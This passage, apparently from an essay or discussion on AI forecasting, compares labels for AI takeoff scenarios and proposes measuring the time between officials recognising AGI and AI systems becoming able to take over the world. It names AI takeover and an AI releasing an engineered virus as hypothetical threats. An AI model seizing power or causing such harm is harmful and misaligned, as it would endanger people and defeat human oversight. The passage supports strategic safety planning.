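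Other proposed terms are based on what people fear. "Concentrated" and "distributed" describe whether takeoff happens within one project or country or across many. These terms are the clearest for discussing power, but they are little help in judging whether safety methods will carry over, since many companies could adopt the same dangerous technique at once. "Economic" and "atomic" describe whether rapid growth comes before AI that can do something physically overwhelming, such as releasing an engineered virus. They capture the main dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but writers would have to explain "atomic" every time.

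Another commenter proposed what may be the most useful measure for planning, the time between when senior officials realize that AGI is coming and when AI systems are first able to take over the world. Governments could take unprecedented action during that period. Its length depends on who is in office as well as on how AI develops, so two countries could have very different amounts of time to prepare for the same takeoff.
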